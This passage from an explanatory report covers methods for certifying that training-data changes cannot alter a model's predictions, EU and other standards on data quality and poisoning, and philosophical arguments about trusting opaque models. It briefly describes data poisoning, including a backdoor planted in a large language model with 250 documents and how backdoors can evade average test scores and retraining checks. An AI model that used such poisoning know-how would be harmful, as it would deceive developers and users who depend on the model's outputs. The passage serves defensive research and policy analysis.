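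The intervals can now shrink during training, but the method is still incomplete because it passes only a separate interval for each weight to the next step. If two weights always rise and fall together, for example, the next step must still allow for one being high while the other is low.

Lorenz and colleagues compared the methods on Two-Moons, using networks with about 100 weights. The AGT figures are for its first version, from *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), which uses linear bounds for the outputs and intervals for the gradients. Linear bounds are often tighter than intervals.

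| Permitted change to each input | AGT (first version) | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8% certified | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Time per pass through the data (at 0.0001) | 0.04 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 19 seconds |

The more precise method made a difference only for the largest changes. On a breast cancer dataset, it certified 94% of test cases against changes of 0.001, compared with 83% for FullCert. Against changes of 0.01, it certified 51%, compared with 38% for FullCert. Computing time grows quickly with network size. One pass took 0.75 seconds for a network with 27 weights and 27.7 seconds for one with 152.

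Because MIBP-Cert works with equations, T(D) can describe much more specific errors. Lorenz and colleagues used a survey of 714 adults over 50 to predict how often people visit a doctor. Some respondents had not answered the question about mental health, so T(D) let each missing answer take any valid value. The method proved that 98.6% of the test predictions would stay the same. The figure was 95.8% when missing answers to all 14 questions could take any value, and 91.5% when people might have rated their mental health one level too high.

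Lorenz and colleagues write that such optimism could change the remaining 8.5% of predictions. However, the method is incomplete, so failing to prove that a prediction is stable does not show that it could change. Stable predictions may also be wrong. This model was right about only 56.3% of the people even when all the survey answers counted as accurate.

### Exact certification

Treating a whole training run as one problem avoids losing precision between steps. Sosnin and colleagues tested this on a ten-weight model trained for 14 steps on 128 points, any one of which might have the wrong label. Using intervals, they calculated ranges for the ten weights with a total width of 340 in about 2 seconds. Solving each step exactly reduced the width to 199 and took about 5 minutes, while solving all 14 steps together reduced it to 15 and took 54 minutes. These last ranges could not be narrower,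 because some label flip produced each end of every range.

Even perfect intervals can contain combinations of weights that no dataset produces, so some stable predictions would still go uncertified. In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues published a method that avoids this by including the test in the same optimisation problem. The problem has three parts:

- For each training example, a yes-or-no variable records whether the attacker has changed it. At most n of these can be "yes", and other variables hold the changed labels and inputs.
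- Equations link the weights at each step to those at the step before, using the usual gradient and update rule.
- The final weights determine the prediction for every test example. The solver looks for the changes to the data that cause the most wrong predictions.

This problem is called a mixed-integer program because some variables must be whole numbers and others can take any value. The solver splits the possible changes into groups and discards a group once it has proved that nothing in it does more damage than the worst attack found so far. At any time, it has an attack that works and a proven upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When the attack's damage equals the limit, the answer is exact, which makes the method sound and complete. If the solver runs out of time, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

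To speed up the search, a separate routine retrains the model on many promising sets of changes at once. Sosnin and colleagues also narrow the ranges of the variables before the search begins.

They tested the method only on linear models, with an hour of computing for each problem:

| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Changes the attacker could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 80 | 20 | replace 8 examples |
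| Half-moons | 100 | 40 | flip various numbers of labels |
| Diabetes | 320 | 89 | change 50 labels by up to 0.5 each |

On the half-moons data, the solver proved the worst case only for fewer than six flipped labels. Sosnin and colleagues consider it possible for the retraining routine to try every combination of up to about four flips, so the optimisation extended exact results only slightly beyond brute force in this test. It has a clearer advantage when the attacker can change numbers by any amount up to a limit, because brute force cannot try the infinitely many possible datasets.

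The worst attack on the diabetes model made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling. Such results can help researchers design defences because they show what the most damaging changes look like, rather than only putting an upper limit on the damage.

The faster methods, including AGT and MIBP-Cert, could not certify any test predictions in any of these settings. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets. Replacing eight examples in a batch of 20 can change 40% of the average gradient, whereas replacing eight in a batch of 10,000 hardly changes it. The exact method works at this scale but is too slow for larger datasets. A developer with a few hundred examples and a neural network may therefore have no useful method for certifying a single model.

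### The gap to large networks

The experiments above are very far from the training of a large language model. Exact certification has worked for models with about ten weights and MIBP-Cert for networks with around a hundred, while the largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning tests had 13 billion. AGT has handled larger image networks, but only by fixing the early layers and certifying the fine-tuning of the last ones. Its guarantee therefore assumes that the fixed layers are trustworthy, as with ensembles built on pretrained features.

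The number of training steps is probably a greater obstacle than the number of weights, at least for intervals, which require only modest computation. AGT's MNIST model took three steps, and its electricity model took about 200 with the largest batches. If the intervals grew by only 1% per step, 10,000 steps would multiply their width by about 10⁴³. Exact methods avoid this growth, but their equations need another copy of every weight for each step.

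Language models also use operations that are difficult to bound. They choose each token from tens of thousands of possibilities, and AGT already performs poorly with the ten classes of MNIST. The usual loss function for such choices involves exponentials, which a mixed-integer program cannot represent exactly. The exact method instead uses simpler losses built from straight lines or squares.

Rounding is probably a smaller problem. FullCert uses ordinary PyTorch arithmetic, so its computed limits could be slightly wrong, but Lorenz and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

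Progress may come from training procedures that are easier to certify, or from hybrid methods that use exact computation only where intervals lose the most precision. Lorenz and colleagues propose such hybrids and note that methods for certifying trained networks were also limited to small models at first.

### Deleting data and protecting privacy

A set that contains all reachable weights has uses beyond bounding the effects of poisoning. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses AGT's sets to bound a model's error on new data, and Sosnin and colleagues apply them to data deletion and privacy.

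When people ask a company to delete their data, retraining the model without those data may be expensive. If the company used AGT to allow for the removal of up to n examples, it can check whether the model would give the same answer to a given query after retraining without any n of them. If so, it can keep answering that query without retraining until it has received n requests. Removal produced the tightest limits of the perturbation models that Sosnin and colleagues compared, because the program has to consider only existing examples.

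This is a proof, whereas influence functions only estimate the effect of a deletion. But the deleted examples still shaped the weights, so someone who obtained the weights might recover information about those examples. The company would also need a retrained model for any query without a certificate. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not meet the usual definitions of machine unlearning, which require the model itself to be identical or statistically close to a retrained one.

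For privacy, the company can add noise to each answer instead of to the training. The amount depends on how much one person's record could change the answer. A classifier that answers 0 or 1 could in principle change by 1, so the standard method adds enough noise to hide a change of that size. This is wasteful if AGT has proved that the answer would survive the replacement of n′ records. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) introduced a way to use such proofs. It replaces the 1 with a smaller measure called smooth sensitivity, which is at most

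e^(−βn′), where β is at most ε/6.

Suppose ε is 2 and an answer is stable against 15 replacements. With β = 1/3, the sensitivity is at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. The company adds random noise to the model's answer, 0 or 1, and reports 1 if the total is above 0.5. About 18% of the reported answers would differ from the model's predictions with the standard noise, compared with about 1.3% with noise based on the certificate.

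In tests on artificial data, retinal scans and film reviews, this method was nearly as accurate as the model without noise, at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the standard method needed. It helped most when the classes were well separated or the dataset was large. Answers near the boundary between two classes have no certificate and need as much protection as before. Each answer also uses part of the total privacy allowance, so a company that expects millions of queries may do better to add noise during training.

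## Training data checks in standards and law

Most standards and laws on AI require developers to manage their training data well and to document how they do it. Few address how different training data would change a model, and none of the main ones requires a certificate of robustness or a proof of training.

### Lists of trustworthiness criteria

In 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI set out seven requirements in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly publish several documents on the subject. ISO/IEC 22989 describes the characteristics, ISO/IEC TR 24028 surveys threats to them, and the ISO/IEC 5259 series deals with data quality.

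All three treat data quality, poisoning and robustness as more than one criterion, but they divide them differently:

| List | Data quality | Data poisoning | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | under "privacy and data governance" | under both "privacy and data governance" and "technical robustness and safety" | under "technical robustness and safety" |
| NIST framework | no heading of its own | under "secure and resilient" | under "valid and reliable" |
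| ISO/IEC | a separate series of standards | one of several security threats | a separate characteristic |

The expert group also wanted developers to document how they gathered and labelled their data, which it counted as part of transparency. NIST's framework makes a similar point under "accountable and transparent". It adds that linking a system's decisions to subsets of the training data, as data attribution aims to do, can help with accountability and transparency.

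These divisions can leave gaps. The incorrect $16 taxi fare is a data quality problem if an employee mistyped it and a security problem if a rival planted it, but the trained weight is 7 either way. If one team handles data quality and another handles security, each may assume that the other will find the error. A third team that tests robustness by slightly changing the distances will not find it.

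### What the ISO/IEC standards measure

ISO/IEC 24029 is the main international standard on the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, surveys the available methods, and its second, from 2023, explains how to use mathematical proofs. The proofs concern four properties of a trained network:

- Stability: whether the output stays the same over a given range of inputs.
- Sensitivity: how much the output varies over that range.
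- Relevance: how much each part of the input contributes to the output.
- Reachability: which outputs or states the network can produce from a given set of inputs.

ISO/IEC 24029 covers only altered inputs to a network whose weights are fixed. Its "stability" differs from the uniform stability of a training algorithm, which concerns replaced training examples. A developer could truthfully report that a network is stable under the standard even if changing one training label would have produced a very different network. Extending the standard to training data would require new tools, because methods that analyse one finished network cannot follow a training run.

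The ISO/IEC 5259 series defines measures of data quality. Its second part, published in 2024, takes some characteristics, such as accuracy, completeness and consistency, from older standards for databases and adds others that matter for machine learning, including balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness. Many of the measures are ratios. For example, if 980 of 1,000 taxi rides have a recorded fare, the fares are 98% complete. Each organisation chooses its own targets, because an error rate that is harmless in a film recommender may be dangerous in a tumour detector. Other parts of the series cover management, labelling and governance.

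A ratio gives every record the same weight, so it is a poor way to detect poisoning. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their largest model with 250 documents. If those documents were the only faults in the model's training data, its measured accuracy would still exceed 99.999%.

Companies can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), a standard for managing AI within an organisation. It includes controls for data quality and provenance. An auditor checks that the company has a process for recording where its data came from and that staff follow it. Certification does not show that a particular model was trained on a particular dataset.

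### European standards in preparation

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives some standards legal force. A developer who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal.

All but one of these standards are still in development. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. The two bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and an extension to August 2025. They published the standard on quality management in October 2026.

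The European drafts still have separate standards for dataset quality and governance, bias, accuracy and robustness, and cybersecurity, so it may remain unclear who tests for the effects of changed data. The drafts' main addition should be a link to the law. ISO/IEC 5259 provides ways to measure how representative a dataset is, but developers also need to know how representative it must be under the Act.

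### Article 10: data governance

The Act's strictest data rules apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 10 requires developers of such systems to manage their training, validation and test data in ways that suit the system's purpose. Paragraph 2 lists what this must cover:

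- design choices;
- how the developer collected the data, where they came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected them;
- preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and updating;
- assumptions about what the data measure and represent;
- whether enough suitable data are available;
- possible biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination;
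- measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases;
- gaps or shortcomings that stand in the way of compliance, and ways to deal with them.

Paragraph 3 requires the data to be relevant, representative enough and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the people on whom the developer intends the system to be used. Under paragraph 4, the data must reflect the particular place and setting of use, as far as the system's purpose requires.

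The words "to the best extent possible" are important because hardly any large dataset, including popular benchmarks, is free of errors. The summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 10* page omits these words and describes the required data simply as "free of errors", but the summary has no legal force.

These requirements closely match the four properties that Ashmore and colleagues listed. Article 10 does not mention tampering, and a developer can meet most of paragraph 2 with good documentation.

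A 2026 amendment moved the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias out of Article 10 and into a new Article 4a. Developers must delete this data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Deletion protects the people concerned, but it could make a training run harder to verify. If the model was trained on the deleted records, nobody could later replay the steps that used them.

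### Article 15: robustness and data poisoning

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It covers robustness and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs.

Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. If a system keeps learning after its release, the developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs become training data for later versions.

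Data poisoning appears in paragraph 5, on cybersecurity. As the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the text, systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the training dataset;
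- model poisoning, which manipulates pretrained components used in training;
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes;
- attacks on confidentiality, and attacks that exploit flaws in the model.

Including pretrained components is valuable because many certificates of robustness assume they are trustworthy. But the paragraph sets no figures and leaves the developer to choose the perturbation model and the permitted change in outputs. A developer might argue that removing outliers is enough. The Commission must encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually supply these figures.

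The paragraph also refers only to third parties, so it does not cover a developer who plants a backdoor or an honest annotator who mislabels a thousand scans. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that both deliberate and accidental changes to training data can alter a model's outputs. Accidental changes fall mainly under Article 10, which requires good data but does not require testing how much the remaining errors matter.

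Checklists can weaken the requirement further. *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns it into yes-or-no items. One item is whether the developer has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. A developer who tested the model on blurred photographs could answer yes without considering the training data.

### When the rules apply

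Neither article applied in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both, partly because the standards were late.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 10 and 15, sensitive uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 15, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
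| Public summary of training data for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. In 2029, a hospital could therefore still buy a diagnostic system whose developer never had to meet Article 10. Even exempt systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities.

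The amendment also affects how developers can show compliance. Many products with digital parts will have to meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. An AI system that meets that law's conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, including those on poisoning. According to the preamble, this holds only as far as the developer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. An assessor should therefore check whether the declaration covers training data or only ordinary software security.

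### What a European assessor can see

Developers of high-risk systems must prepare technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Annex 4*, this documentation must describe the training methods. Where relevant, it must also describe the training data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected the data, and the labelling and cleaning methods.

For most of the sensitive uses, developers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, with biometric systems the main exception. For regulated products such as medical devices, an independent organisation called a notified body often performs the assessment. Annex VII of the Act gives the notified body access to the training, validation and test data where relevant and necessary. The body can require more tests or run its own. It can also request access to the model and its parameters if all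 other reasonable means have failed.

A notified body could use these powers to replay part of a training run or to retrain the model without certain examples. The Act does not require this, nor does it require the developer to make training repeatable, save checkpoints, or commit to the dataset before training. Without that commitment, an assessor who receives a clean dataset two years later may be unable to tell whether the model was trained on it.

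### Summaries for general-purpose models

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *EU explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* sets the format. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

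The summary is meant mainly to help copyright owners and others exercise their rights. Developers that collect data online must list the websites that supplied the most content, which for large companies means the top 10% of domains, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", partly to protect trade secrets, according to the Commission's notice, quoted in ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*

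A newspaper can learn from such a summary that its articles were probably in the training data. The summary is of little use against poisoning, since an attacker could place 250 documents on a site too small to appear in the list. It also doesn't commit the developer to a specific dataset, as a published hash would, so a reader cannot check the summary against the model. Developers must give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, more detail on request, including how they filtered the data and looked for unsuitable sources, but this is still the developer's own account.

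### The TÜV Austria audit catalogue

Private certification can be more specific than the law. TÜV Austria, a company that inspects and certifies products, developed a catalogue for auditing machine learning with researchers at the Johannes Kepler University Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version, which covers secure software development, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics. It ranks applications by how much harm their decisions could do, and applies only to low-risk supervised learning.

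Many of the faults Winter and colleagues discuss are mistakes in handling data. A developer may report a model's performance on the training set as its performance on new cases. Another may copy rare examples to balance the classes before splitting the data, so that copies of the same example end up in both the training and test sets. Such errors are hard to notice from the finished model, but an auditor can find them by examining how the developer divided the data.

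The first version of the catalogue, from 2021, did not use research on data integrity or the stability of learning algorithms, so it left out evidence of how a model depends on its data. Winter and colleagues say both subjects could inform later versions. They also write that the tools for guarantees in machine learning are mathematical proofs together with statistical analysis of the particular implementation.

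### York's safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building safety cases for machine learning. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it.

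At the data stage, an assessor asks for:

1. A list of requirements for the data, covering relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and a justification that they follow from the safety requirements.
2. Three separate datasets, for training, for the developers' own tests and for independent verification.
3. A log of how the team collected, processed and labelled the data, including the reasons for its decisions.
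4. Results showing that the data meet the requirements, with an explanation of any gaps.

The explanation distinguishes this from a checklist. A team that reports having few images of cyclists at night must also explain why the model will still be safe, and an assessor can challenge that argument. At the training stage, developers also log their choices about the model, and both logs depend on the honesty of the people who write them.

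Robustness in AMLAS means that the model performs well when its inputs vary, for example in rain or poor light. AMLAS does not require the team to retrain the model on altered data, but a team could do so and add the results to its argument. The results would help answer an assessor who doubts that the remaining label errors are harmless.

### Aviation

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most extensive guidance. Its second concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, sets objectives for companies seeking approval for AI in aviation. Applicants must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data cover them, trace the data to their sources, check the labels and keep the test data independent.

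The paper then includes an objective to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm. The paper lists replaced data points, added noise, labelling errors, random starting weights and the choice of settings as possible causes of instability. An applicant could meet this objective by retraining the model on altered data and comparing the resulting change with the change caused by using a different random seed alone.

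EASA has a separate objective that the trained model stay stable when its inputs vary. It therefore distinguishes robustness to changes in training data from robustness to changes in inputs, but ISO/IEC 24029 does not. EASA also expects applicants to keep their data and models under version control so that they can reproduce earlier results.

EASA does not specify how many labels to change or how much the outputs may differ as a result. Accidental errors are the main concern, so a company can meet the objective without searching for the worst possible change. The paper is non-binding guidance, and most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

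### Medical devices

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its counterparts in Canada and the United Kingdom published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. Assessors should see evidence that the data represent the intended patients and that the training and test sets are independent. Scans of the same patient or from the same hospital may share features that make the test too easy, so using different files in each set is not enough to make the sets independent.

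In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they collected, cleaned and labelled their data, and how they established the correct answers. It lists data poisoning among the cybersecurity threats to consider. Manufacturers therefore address poisoning in the security part of the file and label quality in the data part, as under the AI Act.

The FDA also allows a manufacturer to get advance approval for planned changes to a model after its release, including retraining on new data. The plan must explain how the manufacturer will manage the new data, retrain the model and test the result. Each new version has to pass the agreed tests. The manufacturer does not have to show beforehand how sensitive the model is to its data, and a model with a backdoor introduced by the new data could still pass the tests.

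### The US commitments on outside auditors

The United States has no equivalent of Articles 10 and 15 for AI in general, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments to the White House in an accord signed in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

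*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

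None of these commitments mentions training data. An auditor of "model safety" might still examine the data, since poisoned data can make a model unsafe, but would need the company's permission and a great deal of computing power. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline. The internal standards due in January could still include controls on data.

### Which questions the instruments cover

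The table compares the instruments on the four questions that verification has to answer.

| Instrument | Are the data fit for the purpose? | Is the training algorithm correct and stable? | Did the stated data and procedure produce the model? | Would different data change the outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | yes | reproducible results | records | poisoning named as a threat |
| NIST framework | yes | no | records | poisoning named as a threat |
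| ISO/IEC 24029 | no | no | no | no |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | yes | no | records | no |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | yes | no specific test | records, with access to data for some assessors | measures against poisoning, but no test |
| AI Act, Article 53 summary | no | no | the developer's summary | no |
| TÜV Austria (2021) | yes | software development; stability left for later | not a separate aspect | left for later |
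| AMLAS | yes | log of choices | logs | no |
| EASA | yes | yes, as an analysis | versioned records | yes, but not the worst case |
| FDA | yes | retraining plans | records | poisoning named as a threat |
| US commitments | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |

Most of the instruments require evidence that the data are fit for their purpose, but only EASA clearly requires evidence of how different training data would affect the model. None requires independent proof that the stated data and procedure produced the model. Even detailed, honest records don't prove this, because a company that trained on something else could produce equally detailed ones.

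Some of this gap reflects the state of the technology. A law that required worst-case certificates today would exclude almost every large model, and zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow for full training runs. A developer could, however, commit to a dataset by hashing it before training, which takes little computation and would let a notified body confirm years later that it had received the same files. The body would still have to replay at least some of the training to link those files to the model.

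## Whether trust in a model requires verified data and algorithms

A doctor who uses a diagnostic model has usually not seen its training data and could not follow its calculations. Philosophers of science disagree about what the doctor needs to know before trusting the result. On one influential view, the process behind the result only needs to be reliable. Checks of the data and the algorithm then matter only as evidence of reliability, and other evidence might replace them.

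### Computational reliabilism

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) developed this view for computer simulations, such as those that forecast epidemics. A simulation has too many steps for anyone to follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such a process epistemically opaque, meaning its user does not know all the steps that matter to the result. If trust required checking every step, nobody could trust a simulation.

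Durán and Formanek's answer builds on process reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup likely, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Computational reliabilism applies the idea to computers:

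if someone believes p because of a result of m, and m is a reliable simulation, the belief in p is justified.

Goldman's theory does not require people to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require reasons to think it is, including reasons to trust the methods that establish reliability. For example, a simulation of segregation between neighbourhoods is not trustworthy if its "random" starting positions come from a faulty random number generator. They admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

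In deep learning, the training data are part of that chain. Under the theory, the doctor does not have to follow the calculation, but someone still needs a reason to think the data were good enough.

### Four indicators of reliability

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence:

- Verification and validation. Verification establishes that the program solves its mathematical model correctly. Validation compares the results with the real world, with the intended use in mind.
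- Robustness analysis. Researchers build models with different structures and see whether they agree. In one case, a simulation of individual Italians and a coarser one of linked populations agreed closely on when a flu epidemic would peak. The coarser one predicted 5% to 10% more infections, which the researchers traced to its assumption that people mix evenly.
- A record of successes and failures. Techniques that work tend to survive, and developers learn from those that fail.
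- Expert knowledge. Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether the results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

They do not say how much weight each indicator should have.

### The extension to medical AI

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it is reliable, staff are justified in believing that a dose is right, even though nobody can explain how the system calculated it. They add that some indicators need adjusting for AI, but mostly don't specify how.

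A justified belief does not determine what someone should do. If a reliable algorithm finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) describe the list of indicators as open-ended and unranked, and they also expect doctors to understand the input data and its quality.

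*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) sorts the indicators into three groups. The first, technical performance, covers accuracy, error rates, and how developers collect and curate data. The second, scientific practice, concerns whether the system builds on accepted concepts and theories. The third covers debate, testing and replication by the wider community. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds complementarity, or how much better people and an AI system do together than either does alone.

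Good data practices therefore count as evidence of reliability, but the theory has no rule for when they are necessary. Durán accepts that the indicators may conflict and does not settle how to rank or weigh them.

### What verification means for a trained network

Modelers who simulate an epidemic write down equations for how the disease spreads. They can then check whether the program's output approximates the true solution of those equations. If the forecast is wrong, they can ask separately whether the program or the equations are at fault.

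A trained network has no such equations. Gradient checks, machine-checked proofs and proofs of training cover the training program and its run, but none compares the learned function with a full description of what it should compute. Engineers can check the function only against partial requirements, for example that slight noise in a scan must not change the diagnosis.

Training data play much of the role that equations play in a simulation, so verifying a deep learning system includes checking its data. One definition of verification that Durán and Formanek quote already includes "the correctness of the input data". But data can be correct only relative to a description of what they should represent, such as the definitions that Larson and Leach wrote for the tobacco documents.

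Trust in a network has to depend more on validation than trust in a simulation does, yet the validation is often less independent. Simulation researchers can compare their results with measurements that were not used to build the model. A network's test data usually come from the same collection as its training data, with labels from the same source. If both sets contain memos mislabelled as "letter", a network that repeats the mistake scores higher than one that labels the memos correctly.

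The other indicators also apply imperfectly to deep learning. A record of success applies to a particular set of weights, and retraining produces a new set. Experts can judge the data and the outputs, but the network has no written assumptions for them to examine.

### Robustness to training data as an indicator

Durán and Formanek, following the philosopher Michael Weisberg, hold that robustness analysis must compare models that differ in structure, not merely in their parameters or starting conditions. Retraining a model on altered data does not meet this condition. Agreement between structurally different models is informative because models with different simplifications are unlikely to share the same mistake.

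Changing a network's training data can meet this condition, depending on the size and kind of change, because the data contain most of the network's assumptions about the world. Two models trained on scans from different hospitals, with labels from different doctors, resemble the two flu simulations. But if the datasets differ in only ten labels out of 50,000, the models share nearly all their assumptions and would probably agree whether or not those assumptions are true.

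A certificate of robustness is stronger than robustness analysis in that it covers every dataset in the perturbation model instead of a few examples. However, these datasets are usually very similar. The certificate is good evidence that a diagnosis does not depend on a few bad records, but weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

### The case for explanations

Many philosophers and computer scientists think that trust requires some account of how the model reached its output. Their best examples are faults that accuracy scores miss. Durán discusses a 2015 study by Caruana and colleagues in which models that predict the risk from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it partly reflected the different care these patients receive. A hospital that used the scores to send them home would have removed the care that kept them safe. Someone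 who can see how asthma affects the score might notice the problem.

Explanations can also reveal value judgements. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) consider a system that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on how the system weighs pain against a longer life, and an opaque system gives doctor and patient little chance to question that trade-off.

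Durán and Jongsma object that an explanation often comes from a second algorithm, which may be opaque too. A heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered to a model's output is useful only if the program that drew it is right. Explaining that program would require a third algorithm, and so on.

This objection is weaker than it appears. Computational reliabilism also rests on reasons that themselves need justification, and an explanation can be useful without being certain. If a heat map suggests that a model recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a tester can remove the snow and see whether the answer changes. Durán and Jongsma themselves accept transparency as an additional indicator and at one point call it necessary. Véliz and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the rest of Durán and Jongsma's argument. But even a correct explanation describes only what the model does with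 its inputs, so it cannot show that the labels were right.

### The case for fresh tests

Another view is that good results on new cases are enough, whatever the training data were. It has a mathematical basis, which Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain. If the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will meet, and nobody used them to choose the model, then the model's score on them is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. For N test cases, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

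P(score differs from true accuracy by δ or more) ≤ 2e^(−2Nδ²).

With 10,000 cases, the chance of an error of two percentage points or more is below one in a thousand. The formula does not depend on the training data, the algorithm or the number of weights, so it would hold even if the developer had lied about all of them.

Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone understood how it works, which is a precedent for trusting a model without understanding its workings. Ratti and Zuchowski examine how well this comparison holds in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information.

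The conditions of the guarantee are also hard to meet. If developers try several models on the same test set and keep the best one, the test set is no longer independent of the model they chose. Test cases from one hospital are not a random sample of patients elsewhere. The estimate is also an average, so a backdoor does not affect it if the trigger never appears in the test. According to Grote and colleagues, Vandenburgh argues that knowledge requires a model not only to predict accurately but also to use the right features and stay accurate if circumstances differ somewhat.

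Fresh tests can justify trust in a model's average performance without any check of its training, if conditions stay the same and nobody is trying to deceive the tester. If the tester suspects tampering, evidence about the data and training is much harder to replace.

### The case for accountable institutions

Patients cannot evaluate explanations or test results themselves, so they rely on the hospital, the regulator and the courts, which can demand evidence, withdraw a product and compensate people it harms. On this view, patients place their trust in those institutions, not in the model. Vandenburgh's *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) notes that algorithms resemble human witnesses in reporting conclusions from complex reasoning, but cannot be held accountable for them. Durán and a co-author survey the philosophical debate, much of which concerns whether trust needs an "extra factor"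 beyond reliability, such as accountability.

Institutions can act even when nobody fully understands the technology. Durán and Jongsma observe that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners they cannot fully explain.

But accountability requires evidence, and if the developer never committed to a dataset, a court faces the same problem as a safety assessor. Institutions may also lack settled rules. Grote and colleagues note that people disagree about how much judges should rely on algorithmic risk scores, and they use this disagreement to argue against computational reliabilism. That view appeals to expertise and past success, which presupposes that the field has sound standards for using such systems, but the systems are disrupting those standards.

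### Which process has to be reliable

Reliabilism faces an older difficulty, the generality problem. The process that produces a result belongs to many kinds at once, and these can differ in reliability. Suppose dose-AI is right for 95% of all patients but only 70% of those over 90. A dose for a 92-year-old then comes from both a 95% reliable process and a 70% reliable one. If we keep narrowing the description until it fits only this patient on this day, the process is either 100% or 0% reliable, depending on whether the dose is right.

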